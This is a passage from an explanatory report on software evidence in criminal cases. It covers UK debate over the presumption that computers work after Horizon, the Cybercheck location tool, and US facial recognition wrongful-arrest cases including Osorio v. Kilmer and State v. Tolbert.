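The Act did not cover about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted in benefit fraud cases. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review of those cases was still late. The Act also left out people who had used Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. In the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Beamish said that fewer than 30 people were in this group and that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal. The woman it had prosecuted had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

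### Attempts to change the presumption

In May 2022, more than a year after *Hamilton*, a minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it (Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022)). But in January 2025, a new government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable.

The Ministry of Justice wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an algorithm. It proposed to leave out material that a device merely records, including text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of what was on a phone. Without a limit, prosecutors would have to prove that every phone and camera worked, and ordinary cases would take much longer. But the proposed boundary is hard to defend in places, since a breathalyser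 also calculates its result from a sensor reading and can get it wrong. In their *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argued that both the presumption and the old section 69 are outdated for AI systems. An AI program can operate exactly as its designers intended and still give a wrong answer, so proof that "the computer was working" would establish little.

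The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and the government had published no response by December. An amendment proposed in the House of Lords in February 2026 would have brought back section 69. Baroness Chakrabarti's revised version, which the House debated on 10 March, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in three situations: if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

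This version met much of the objection about cost, because an undisputed text message would need no proof. The minister still preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. Lord Arbuthnot said she had written to him that day that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication under a strict statutory process. He replied that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a faulty system without access to it, a question the amendment left to later rules of court. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister promised further work.

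On 1 May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The draft concerned compliance with existing laws on hearsay and computer records, so it was narrower than the Lords' proposal. It was not among the changes in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June. Neither step abolished the presumption.

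Requiring prosecutors to disclose a system's known errors whenever a defendant disputes its output would address the problem more directly. This rule would not require a certificate for every camera, and would have given Misra's lawyers the notes they needed. English prosecutors already have a general duty to disclose material that helps the defence, so the new rule would mainly remove the excuse that nobody had asked the software supplier.

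### What Cybercheck claimed to do

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company founded by Adam Mosher, developed Cybercheck. Prosecutors in a New York case said nearly 300 American law enforcement agencies had used it in almost 8,000 cases by 2023. The company said Cybercheck used machine learning to search huge parts of the web for social media profiles, email addresses and other public information, and to link them to a suspect. Cybercheck reports could state that the suspect's "cyber profile" had connected to a wireless device near a crime scene at a particular time.

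Cybercheck had considerable appeal for police, who for years had obtained warrants for Google's location records to find out whose phones had been near a crime. Police1's *Leverage ‘CyberDNA’ to identify and geolocate suspects*, a promotional article, explains that Google stopped storing those histories centrally in December 2024 and presents Cybercheck as an alternative. In it, the company's executive vice president, Rob Lindsay, complained that the judicial process can put "roadblocks" in the way of other surveillance methods, and praised open-source data because investigators could use it at any point. This convenience also removed a judicial check, since police who buy a report on public data do not have to explain the method to a judge first.

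Mosher put Cybercheck's accuracy above 90%. In a Texas murder investigation, Cybercheck's report gave a figure of 97.25% for the finding that a suspect's profile had connected to a wireless printer near the roadside field where deputies had found the victim's body. That figure means little without an explanation of how it was calculated. It could be the share of correct matches in an experiment, or only a confidence estimate generated by the program.

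Even on a generous reading, the 97.25% figure would not be the probability that the suspect was there. Suppose the program wrongly places 2.75% of absent people at the scene and always detects anyone who was present. If police check 40 people who knew the victim, and one of them was there, the program will place that person at the scene along with, on average, about one of the other 39. The reports on these two people would look the same, so a report placing someone at the scene would be right only about half the time.

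### What Mosher said under oath and what the courts did

At the murder trial of Adarus Black in Summit County, Ohio, Mosher testified that there was no need to show how Cybercheck reached its conclusions. He said they came from open data, so a skilled investigator who understood machine learning would reach exactly the same results. This claim was the company's best defence, because an independent expert could in principle have tested it without seeing the source code.

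Rob Lee, an expert on open-source investigation at the SANS Institute, where Mosher had taken more than a dozen courses, later examined Cybercheck reports with a team of researchers. They doubted that some of the information could have come from public sources. A record that a certain phone contacted a certain router at 9:15 one evening is normally held on the phone, on the router or by someone who intercepted the signal, not on a public website. Without such records, the location Cybercheck reported was a guess, and if the company did have them, it needed to explain how it got them.

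The jury heard Mosher's evidence and convicted Black. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much Cybercheck contributed. Other courts excluded Cybercheck evidence. A New York judge did so in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or that experts generally accepted it. An Ohio judge excluded a Cybercheck analysis after Mosher refused to disclose the method.

In April 2024, lawyers for two men accused of murder in a robbery in Akron, Ohio, demanded Cybercheck's code and algorithm. According to the AI Incident Database, they also alleged that Mosher had lied under oath about his expertise and made false claims about when and where the technology had been used. One of the lawyers, Donald Malarcik, called it shocking that prosecutors still relied on Mosher as an expert. Mosher did not answer detailed questions about the allegations, and a company executive declined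 to comment, citing pending court cases.

Police had also used Cybercheck to justify arrests. New York's state police cited it in the 2023 criminal complaint against Edward Holley, a longtime suspect in the 2003 murder of Megan McDonald. Gomez (2024) reported in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* that messages between an investigator and Mosher showed that both knew prosecutors had concerns about the evidence and that it might not be usable in court. By then, Holley had faced a murder charge. Excluding unreliable evidence at trial protects the verdict but comes too late to prevent an arrest.

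### Who was supposed to check

In both sets of prosecutions, several people had a chance to question the software before a jury relied on it. The table shows what each of them lacked.

| Stage | Horizon | Cybercheck |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The Post Office had Fujitsu's assurances but no independent review of whether the accounts could support a prosecution | Police had the company's accuracy figures but no independent validation study |
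| Investigation | Auditors could count the cash but could not check Horizon's total | Detectives received a place and a time without the records behind them |
| Charging | The Post Office's lawyers acted for the alleged victim and did not properly pursue the error records | Prosecutors depended on Mosher to explain the method |
| Defence | Subpostmasters lacked the logs, the list of known bugs and usually the money for an expert | Defence lawyers lacked the code, the method and the underlying data |
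| Trial | Courts presumed that the computer worked, and the supplier's engineer did not mention known bugs | Juries could hear Mosher unless a judge first excluded the evidence |

The easiest check would have been a test before either system was used. Before buying Cybercheck, a police department could have given the company the names of 100 officers, asked which of them had been near a certain building on a certain night, and compared the answers with the duty roster. The Post Office could have tested Horizon similarly by running invented transactions through a branch, interrupting the connection or pressing a key repeatedly, and checking whether the balance was still right. But this would have found only the faults that the testers thought to provoke, so the Post Office also needed a way to learn from complaints.

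The Post Office received many complaints about Horizon but dealt with them one at a time. Subpostmasters who rang the helpline often heard that nobody else had the problem. An unexplained shortfall looks like theft or carelessness when considered alone, but hundreds of them suggest a fault in the system. The pattern started to become public in 2009, when Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and they and others formed a campaign group. Defence lawyers who challenged Cybercheck also benefited from comparing cases, because they could easily check with another court whether a witness had testified there as claimed.

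Compulsory disclosure, with enough money to pay experts to read the records, finally exposed Horizon's faults. Disclosure worked because the records existed and the Post Office could get them. With Cybercheck, nobody outside the company could establish what records a report was based on, so an order to disclose them might have produced nothing. The effective safeguard against Cybercheck was the judge's power to exclude evidence that the prosecution had not shown to be reliable. American courts generally require whoever offers expert evidence to show its reliability. This helps to explain why some judges rejected Cybercheck within a few years of police first using it, while Horizon's figures supported convictions for well over a decade.

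That protection depends on a defence lawyer asking for a hearing and the case reaching one. Jo Hamilton's case never did, because she pleaded guilty. A suspect shown a report that puts their phone at a murder scene with 97.25% accuracy may also plead guilty, and then no judge will ask where the number came from. To protect these defendants, prosecutors would have to hand over a tool's test results and known faults before offering a plea deal.

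## Osorio v. Kilmer: arrest on a facial recognition match

In the United States, the main protection against a mistaken arrest is the requirement of probable cause, which means facts showing a fair probability that the person committed the crime. Police now often get a suspect's name from facial recognition software, and some detectives have sought a warrant with little other evidence.

In *Osorio v. Kilmer* (No. 2:26-cv-00004), a federal judge in the Eastern District of Kentucky ruled on 6 November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The facts are still allegations, because the judge ruled on the parties' written claims, before either side had to produce evidence, and had to assume that Alain Vizcay Osorio's account of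 his arrest was true.

### From a face to a list of candidates

The software first finds the face in a picture and adjusts it to a standard size and angle. A neural network then turns the face into a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, which the industry calls a template. Developers train the network on many pictures of the same people, so that two photographs of one person produce similar vectors and photographs of different people usually do not. No single number stands for the width of the nose or the shape of the jaw, so a detective cannot read the vector to learn why two faces matched.

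To compare two faces, the software measures how close their vectors are. One common method, for vectors scaled to the same length, is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. If each vector had only two numbers and the suspect's were (0.6, 0.8), a photograph with the vector (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while one with the vector (1, 0) would score 0.60. The software scores every photograph in the database this way and ranks them by score.

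A score of 0.96 measures the resemblance between two photographs on a scale that the vendor chose. It does not mean there is a 96% chance that they show the same person. Florida police arrested Jalil Richardson after a search rated him an 85 percent match for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he was at work. He spent 86 days in jail, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

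The chance that a match is right also depends on how many faces the software compared. A passport gate performs one-to-one verification, which means it compares the traveller with the photograph in a single passport. Suppose the program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Someone travelling on a stolen passport would then have a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. A detective with a picture of an unknown person needs a one-to-many search, which repeats the comparison for a whole database. With ten million photographs, the same program should return about ten wrong candidates:

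10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, he is one of about eleven people on the list. If he is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the detective usually cannot tell which is the case. Many systems return a fixed number of candidates, so they produce a list even when nobody in the database looks much like the culprit.

Real databases can be larger. Florida's shared system holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. At the same error rate, a search of all 40 million would return about 40 wrong candidates.

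### Accuracy by image quality and group

NIST, which reviewed the DNA programs, also tests facial recognition software on large collections of photographs. In its 2018 tests, which used good portraits and a database of 12 million people, the best programs missed the right person in fewer than 0.2% of searches. But for at least a tenth of the images, age or poor quality lowered the correct match's score until it looked no different from a false one, and a person had to decide. Programs have improved since then, but a miss rate covers only searches for people who are in the database, so it does not show how often the top candidate is wrong when the culprit is not there.

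Crime scene pictures are often much worse than portraits. In the case of Robert Dillon, another man arrested in Florida, an officer used his phone to photograph a restaurant's security screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, according to the lawsuit described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The search still rated Dillon a 93 percent match.

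Errors also vary by group. In 2019, NIST tested 189 programs and found false positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for Black and Asian faces than for white faces. That range came from one-to-one comparisons and differed by program. In one-to-many searches, NIST found more false positives for Black women, though not with every program, and the fairest programs were also among the most accurate. The Western Journal's *AI Algorithms Lead to Series of False Arrests* therefore goes too far when it cites the 10-to-100 range as a fixed feature of the technology. Still, a tenfold difference would turn the ten wrong candidates in the example into a hundred, so a police force needs current results for the version it uses.

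Low error rates can also mislead when they are calculated over every face scanned. Police in Western Australia reported that a 2026 trial of live facial recognition scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. They gave the error rate as 0.0009% of faces scanned, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. But an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that were wrong, which was nearly 4%.

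Former Detroit police chief James Craig estimated that facial recognition would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself, according to ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in Robert Williams's case. Craig was guessing, but the figure is not absurd for a candidate list. In the example above, ten of the eleven people on the list are incorrect matches even when the search succeeds.

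### Why a second look is a weak check

As the usual safeguard, a detective compares the candidate with the original picture. This can catch obvious mistakes, such as a candidate of the wrong age. But the software has already chosen, from millions of people, the few who look most like the suspect, so seeing the resemblance again adds very little evidence. The resemblance would be strong new evidence if detectives had found the candidate another way, such as by tracing a getaway car to its owner.

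Suppose a detective would mistake a random stranger for the culprit once in 50 comparisons, but would mistake a lookalike chosen by the software half the time. If the culprit is not in the database and the search returns ten candidates, the detective will mistake about five of them for the culprit. Judging this check by the detective's accuracy with random strangers would make it seem more reliable than it is.

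Automation bias can weaken the check further, because the detective knows which face the software ranked first. A police force could reduce this bias by showing the reviewer several similar faces without saying which one the search returned. A second reviewer, which the EU's AI Act generally requires for such matches, would help against carelessness but would still be comparing the same two similar faces.

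Witnesses have much the same difficulty. In a photo array, police show a witness the suspect's photograph among "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. If six photographs look equally plausible, a witness who is guessing will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. After a false match, however, the software has selected the suspect for looking like the culprit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, points out in his lawsuit that police choose fillers who resemble the candidate, not the culprit. The innocent candidate may therefore look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do, and an honest witness with a good memory may be more likely to choose him than a witness who is guessing.

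Police could take the fillers from the same search results, so that everyone in the array resembled the culprit, but one of the fillers might then be the culprit. A safer approach is to look for other evidence before showing the photograph to any witness.

### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives the fullest account of the opinion. On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driver's licence was fake and refused, and he left. The bank's cameras had a clear view of his face.

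Some weeks later, Detective Ryan Kilmer confirmed that the licence was fake. He took a screenshot of the man's face from the video and ran it through a facial recognition system. The search linked the picture to a mugshot of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in the name of "Yony Smith Npoles Charon". Kilmer concluded that the profile belonged to Osorio, but the record does not include his reasons.

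Kilmer should have treated the two names as a warning, because Osorio might have used a false name on Facebook or the search might have found two different men. He needed to know which before he asked for a warrant. The pictures in the court file also suggested that Kilmer had the wrong man. Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, haircuts, features and complexions were different.

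Kilmer then signed a criminal complaint saying that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools", compared it with the video, and concluded that the men matched. He did not mention facial recognition. A court issued a warrant, and police arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, in Florida on 9 January 2025. He stayed in custody until 24 January, when he got bail after his extradition to Kentucky. A grand jury indicted him in March on two counts of possessing a forged instrument. Prosecutors dropped the case for good on 7 May, because he had shown that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

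The Florence police department already had a rule that could have prevented this arrest. Under it, facial recognition results were advisory and could not establish probable cause without further investigation. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) has a similar rule in its policy for police, and *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) describes similar rules in some states' laws.

### Probable cause and qualified immunity

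Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. A warrant that looks valid is normally a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. The defence fails if the officer obtained the warrant with false or misleading statements, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and the rest of the complaint would not have established probable cause.

Judge S. Chad Meredith therefore asked what connected Osorio to the bank. Apart from the reference to investigative tools and the claim that the photographs matched, the complaint described only the crime. The judge thought there was good reason to believe the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. The department's policy mattered because it had put Kilmer on notice that he could not rely on the software alone.

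Kilmer relied on *Snyder v. United States*, in which the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, held that an officer does not make a false arrest merely by failing to verify information. Meredith distinguished that case because nobody had accused the officer in *Snyder* of misleading a judge, and because the information came from an FBI file. Official files can also be wrong, but it is sensible to treat them differently because an agency that keeps a record of a named person normally expects other agencies to rely on it, whereas the operators of face search systems warn police not to rely on their results. For example, the sheriff's office that runs Florida's database says its results are never "matches".

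Kilmer's other defence was qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. He argued that Osorio had cited no earlier case forbidding an arrest based only on facial recognition. Meredith replied that the Sixth Circuit had already ruled in *Rieves v. Town of Smyrna* that police may not establish probable cause with unreliable evidence, and in *Tlapanco v. Elges* that they may not obtain an arrest with recklessly false statements.

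Meredith added that the violation would have been obvious even without those cases. He imagined a detective who walks down a street after a bank robbery and asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person he passes. When the toy gives a positive answer about one of them, the detective applies for a warrant and reports that he used investigative tools. In Meredith's view, any reasonable officer would know this was not enough. He accepted that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy but thought trusting either without question was much the same in principle.

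The comparison understates the software's value because, unlike the toy's answer, a search result depends on the person's face. A much more accurate search could provide strong evidence by itself. Suppose the false match rate were one in a billion, the database held ten million photographs, and there were an even chance that the culprit was in it and the program would find him. On average, a search would return 0.5 correct candidates and 0.01 wrong ones, so about 98% of candidates would be correct. But someone would have to measure the false match rate on pictures like the one in the case, and there is no sign that Kilmer had such a figure. Without it, he could not know whether the chance that his result was correct was closer to 98% or to the one in eleven of the earlier example.

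The ruling also leaves open how much an honest and careful comparison by eye is worth. Kilmer swore that he had compared the two men, but Osorio alleged that Kilmer had used no independent judgment, and the men looked plainly different, so Meredith did not have to decide the question. If such a comparison counts as corroboration, nearly every detective could satisfy the rule. If the next defendant looks exactly like the suspect, the comparison will seem more convincing, even though the software chose him because of that resemblance.

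Meredith refused to end the case on the pleadings and let Osorio file an amended complaint. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still win immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges.

### Williams and Woodruff: when a witness agrees

The ACLU calls the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit the first documented wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition. Police had searched with a grainy, badly lit picture of a shoplifter who was not looking at the camera. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new restrictions on its police. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Detroit police no longer arrest people on search results alone, or on the results of a photo array that came from a search.

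The second restriction goes further than the ruling in *Osorio*, and the case of Porcha Woodruff shows why it is useful. After a carjacking, Detroit police ran petrol station video through facial recognition and put an old photograph of Woodruff in an array, and the victim picked her. Police arrested her at home in February 2023 while she was getting children ready for school. She was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail before police admitted their mistake.

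Woodruff sued the officer who had prepared the warrant, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the officer in its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief that an identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive, meaning it steers the witness towards one person.

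Michigan is also in the Sixth Circuit, so both judges were applying the same appeals court's law. Their rulings are legally consistent because Woodruff's case included an eyewitness, while Osorio alleged that there was nothing except the match. The eyewitness identification adds less evidence than it seems to, though. A victim has seen the culprit and may notice that the suspect is someone else, so the photo array has some value as a check. But if the search returned a good lookalike, the victim's choice largely repeats what the software found. Unless courts allow for this, a detective could meet the requirement in *Osorio* by showing a witness six photographs. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

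### Dillon, Lipps and Killinger: contrary evidence

Evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face is a much better test of a match. In several cases, police had such evidence or could easily have obtained it.

The search that led to Dillon began after a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, in November 2023. A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photograph from an array. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived about 300 miles away in Fort Myers. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the warrant application left out the poor quality of the picture, Dillon's denial, and a licence plate search that suggested his vehicles had not been in the area. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports that Dillon had also told an officer by phone about a scar running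 from his hairline to his nose.

Police never asked McDonald's who had paid for the order the suspect was collecting, according to the lawsuit. A payment record would have been a much stronger check than another look at Dillon's face, because an innocent lookalike would have no reason to appear in it. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer showed he had been at work. These are also Dillon's allegations, and his case is still pending.

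A woman using fake identification stole from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a facial recognition search and gave Fargo police the name of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. In her complaint, Lipps links the match to a photograph on one of the fake IDs, not to a confirmed picture of the thief, according to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*. A Fargo detective looked at her social media and driver's licence and concluded that her face, build and hair matched. US marshals arrested her in July 2025, and she stayed in jail until Christmas Eve. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts.

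Fargo denies that it violated Lipps's rights or that its detective treated the match as a positive identification. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city says its investigators also used other methods, but admits it had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training. The judge in *Osorio* relied on a department's policy. That approach is weaker where no policy exists, because an officer there has had less warning and could find it easier to claim immunity. Claims against the city for poor training partly correct this, and Lipps has brought one.

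Facial recognition software can also lead police to an innocent person when it correctly identifies the face on a fake ID. The same problem arose in Jacksonville, where a sex offender sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from a stranger's Facebook page. The software correctly identified the man in the photographs, and police arrested him.

In September 2023, a casino in Reno, Nevada, received a "100 percent" facial recognition match between Jason Killinger and a man it had banned for falling asleep on the property. Killinger showed the police officer, Richard Jager, several identity documents as evidence that he was a different man, including a driver's licence that met the federal Real ID standard. Jager could have compared Killinger's face with the photograph and name on the licence. Instead, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition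 by Reno police*, he suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department.

Jager called his supervisor, who told him to arrest Killinger and confirm his identity with fingerprints. The fingerprint check, a good way to test a face match, came after the arrest. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody, four of them in handcuffs, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. Jager later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

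The dispute now concerns what Reno taught its officers about such alerts. The casino's security director put the false positive rate at about 10%, but a former guard swore it was closer to half, with up to a dozen false alerts a day at 100% similarity. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a detective who watched video of the banned man concluded that he and Killinger were different people. Her superiors ordered her not to write a report, according to court records. Killinger has settled with the casino and has asked the judge to find the city liable without a trial on that question.

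### The police case for face searches

Police value facial recognition mainly because it can provide a name when an investigation has no other leads. In News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, Robert Swanson, the police chief of Middleburg Heights, Ohio, says a search can now do in minutes what used to take weeks or months. He says the result is not evidence and only gives officers direction. In one shoplifting case, officers compared a search result with a driver's licence photograph. They later arrested the man on a warrant after, they say, he returned to the same shop in the same clothes. The clothes gave police a reason other than his face to believe the match.

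British police use the technology on a larger scale. The Home Office reported more than 25,000 searches of the national police database each month. It also said live facial recognition had helped London's Metropolitan Police find people in cases linked to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. These figures show that police find the software useful, but not how many of the arrests would have happened without it.

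The ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police arrested after false matches between 2019 and June 2026. Middleburg Heights, with about 15,000 residents, ran 1,377 searches in 2025 alone, so the known wrongful arrests are a tiny fraction of all searches. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because a defendant has to learn that police used the software and then prove that it was wrong. Many of the known victims could do this only because they were far from the crime at the time. Someone who lived nearby and had spent the evening alone might not be able to prove the match was false.

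Perritt argues that the remedy for errors is the protections every accused person already has, such as probable cause tests, release before trial, grand juries and preliminary hearings. This is a reasonable objection to banning the technology, since witnesses also accuse innocent people and nobody proposes to ban witnesses. But Osorio had most of these protections. A court issued the warrant without knowing that software had suggested his name, he was held for 15 days before getting bail, and the grand jury indicted him. The case ended because of proof that he had been at work in Nebraska, which Kilmer could have looked for before applying for the warrant.

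## State v. Tolbert: telling the judge and the defence that AI was used

A judge considering a warrant application hears only from the police. The suspect does not know about it and has no lawyer there, so the judge can question only what the application discloses. In *Osorio*, a detective wrote "investigative tools" when he meant facial recognition, and an innocent man went to jail. *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case from Cleveland, Ohio, is harder because a detective again left the software out, but nobody has shown that it identified the wrong man.

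### The killing and the search warrant

On the evening of 14 February 2024, a man in dark Adidas clothes followed another man along East 152nd Street and shot him twice. The victim walked home, and paramedics found his body in the bathtub the next day. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Tolbert* (2025), street cameras recorded the shooting. A few minutes later, they recorded the gunman returning in different trousers. He seemed to be looking for something on the ground, then ran towards number 403, an apartment building.

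Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with similar clothes, hair, build and walk leave the area of the building and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which shares intelligence among police agencies. The centre used Clearview AI, a face search engine with more than 70 billion pictures from the internet, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports the defence. The search returned eight photographs, including two of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). The centre called Tolbert a "likely match". Its report carried a disclaimer that the results were only leads, which investigators had to verify independently.

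Detective Michael Legg applied for a search warrant the same day. He wrote in paragraph 20 of his affidavit, the sworn statement supporting the application, that police had "received an identification" of the suspect from surveillance video through the fusion centre. He added that the man was on parole at 403 East 152nd Street, Apartment 1. He did not mention facial recognition, the other people in the results or the disclaimer. A judge signed the warrant. Police found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment and arrested Tolbert. A grand jury indicted him for murder.

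The application depended on three conclusions. Detectives believed the man in the shop was the gunman, the fusion centre thought he was probably Tolbert, and Tolbert's parole address was Apartment 1. Paragraph 20 combined the last two, and Tolbert's lawyers later argued that the paragraph did not make clear which video the identification came from. The judge could have thought the centre had recognised the gunman in the film of the killing.

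### The test in Franks v. Delaware

Courts presume that an officer's affidavit is truthful. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the US Supreme Court explained how a defendant can overcome that presumption:

1. The defendant makes a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. The court must then hold a hearing.
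2. At the hearing, the defendant must prove that this is more likely than not. In Ohio, an officer is reckless if he had serious doubts about what he wrote, so an honest mistake is not enough.
3. The court sets the false material aside and asks whether the rest of the affidavit still establishes probable cause, which for a search means a fair probability that evidence of a crime is in that place.
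4. If it does not, the warrant is void and the court excludes what the police found.

An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about doing so. For an omission, the court adds the missing facts to the affidavit rather than deleting anything, and the defendant wins only if the fuller affidavit would have failed to show probable cause.

Ohio has a further test, from *State v. Castagnola* (2015). A suspect had said he looked up his victim's address in court records. A detective inferred that the suspect had done this on his computer, but did not tell the judge that this was an inference. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of what police found on the computer, because judges must have a chance to test any significant inference themselves. An inference is significant if it bears directly on probable cause and the reasoning behind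 it is complex. If the officer hid the fact that it was an inference, either intentionally or with conscious indifference, the court excludes the evidence without asking whether an honest affidavit would have been enough. If the officer was only negligent, the court inserts the missing facts and reconsiders probable cause.

### Paragraph 20 under the test

The ACLU argues that "received an identification" was false, because the centre had offered only a likely match based on similar features. It compares this to a Pennsylvania case in which a witness said that a suspect looked "an awful lot like" an attacker, and a federal court found it misleading for the officer to write that the witness had recognised him. Legg also admitted at a hearing that he had received several images and the disclaimer, so he could hardly have thought the centre was certain. Cleveland police told The Record that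 the fusion centre, not the police, had decided to use facial recognition. Even if so, that does not excuse leaving the method out of the affidavit when the centre's report identified it.

If the court deletes paragraph 20, the affidavit shows only that an unnamed man used a three-storey apartment building. Police cannot search any apartment they like just because a suspect lives somewhere in the building, and nothing else in the affidavit points clearly to Apartment 1.

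Prosecutors replied that paragraph 20 had no bearing on probable cause. They said that cameras, not software, had led detectives to the building, and that Legg had also written that the man went in and out through the front entrance. On appeal, they said that this door opens only into Apartment 1. That would be a good answer if Legg had included the detail about the door in his application, but it appears in a police report from the day after he applied, and the judge who signed the warrant never saw it.

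The prosecution has a stronger argument if the court adds facts instead of deleting them. Suppose Legg had written that a face search of the shop video returned eight photographs, that two showed Tolbert, and that Tolbert's parole address was in the building the man had just entered. The address is good corroboration because it does not depend on anyone's appearance. If 30 of a city's 300,000 residents live in a building, a random lookalike from that city has a 1 in 10,000 chance of living there. Even if a search returned eight such lookalikes, the chance that any of them lived there would be less than 1 in 1,000.

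An honest paragraph might therefore have been enough for a warrant, but Tolbert's lawyers said that a state law enforcement database did not list Apartment 1 as his address. The calculation also supports only the conclusion that Tolbert was the man in the shop, so the judge still had to rely on the detectives' comparison of clothes, hair, build and walk to connect that man with the killing.

The result may depend on how the court classifies Legg's wording. If it was a false statement, the court deletes it and the warrant probably fails, but if he only omitted the context, the court adds it and the warrant could survive. The argument for strictness is that officers would have little reason to write accurate affidavits if courts always repaired misleading ones, though it may seem excessive to lose a murder weapon as evidence over a paragraph that the detective could easily have written properly.

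### Two suppression orders and two appeals

On 9 January 2025, Judge Richard McMonagle suppressed the evidence, barring the prosecution from using anything found in the search. He compared the fusion centre to an anonymous informant and said a source who admitted being unreliable would raise "a red flag". The comparison is fair, but judges can issue warrants on anonymous tips if police confirm enough of the details. He therefore still had to decide whether the detectives had confirmed this tip.

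Tolbert had also asked for a hearing on whether the technology was scientifically reliable. McMonagle did not hold one because prosecutors said they would not use facial recognition evidence at trial. Prosecutors commonly leave out such evidence when police use a tool only to find a suspect, which makes the warrant application especially important. If the judge who signs the warrant does not hear about the facial recognition search, its reliability may never come before a judge.

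In the Cuyahoga County Prosecutor's *Notice of Appeal* (2025), the State certified that it had no reasonable possibility of prosecuting the case effectively without the evidence. The Court of Appeals reversed McMonagle's order on 25 September 2025 (2025-Ohio-4469). It sent the case back for him to decide three questions he had not decided: whether Legg made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, whether the rest of the affidavit established probable cause, and whether any hidden inference was significant.

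The court told the trial judge to look again because he had not properly stated his reasons, as Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize Facial Recognition Tech in Warrant, Ohio Court Orders* correctly reported. Some commentators have described this as a ruling that police had probable cause, but the court did not decide that question or approve the search.

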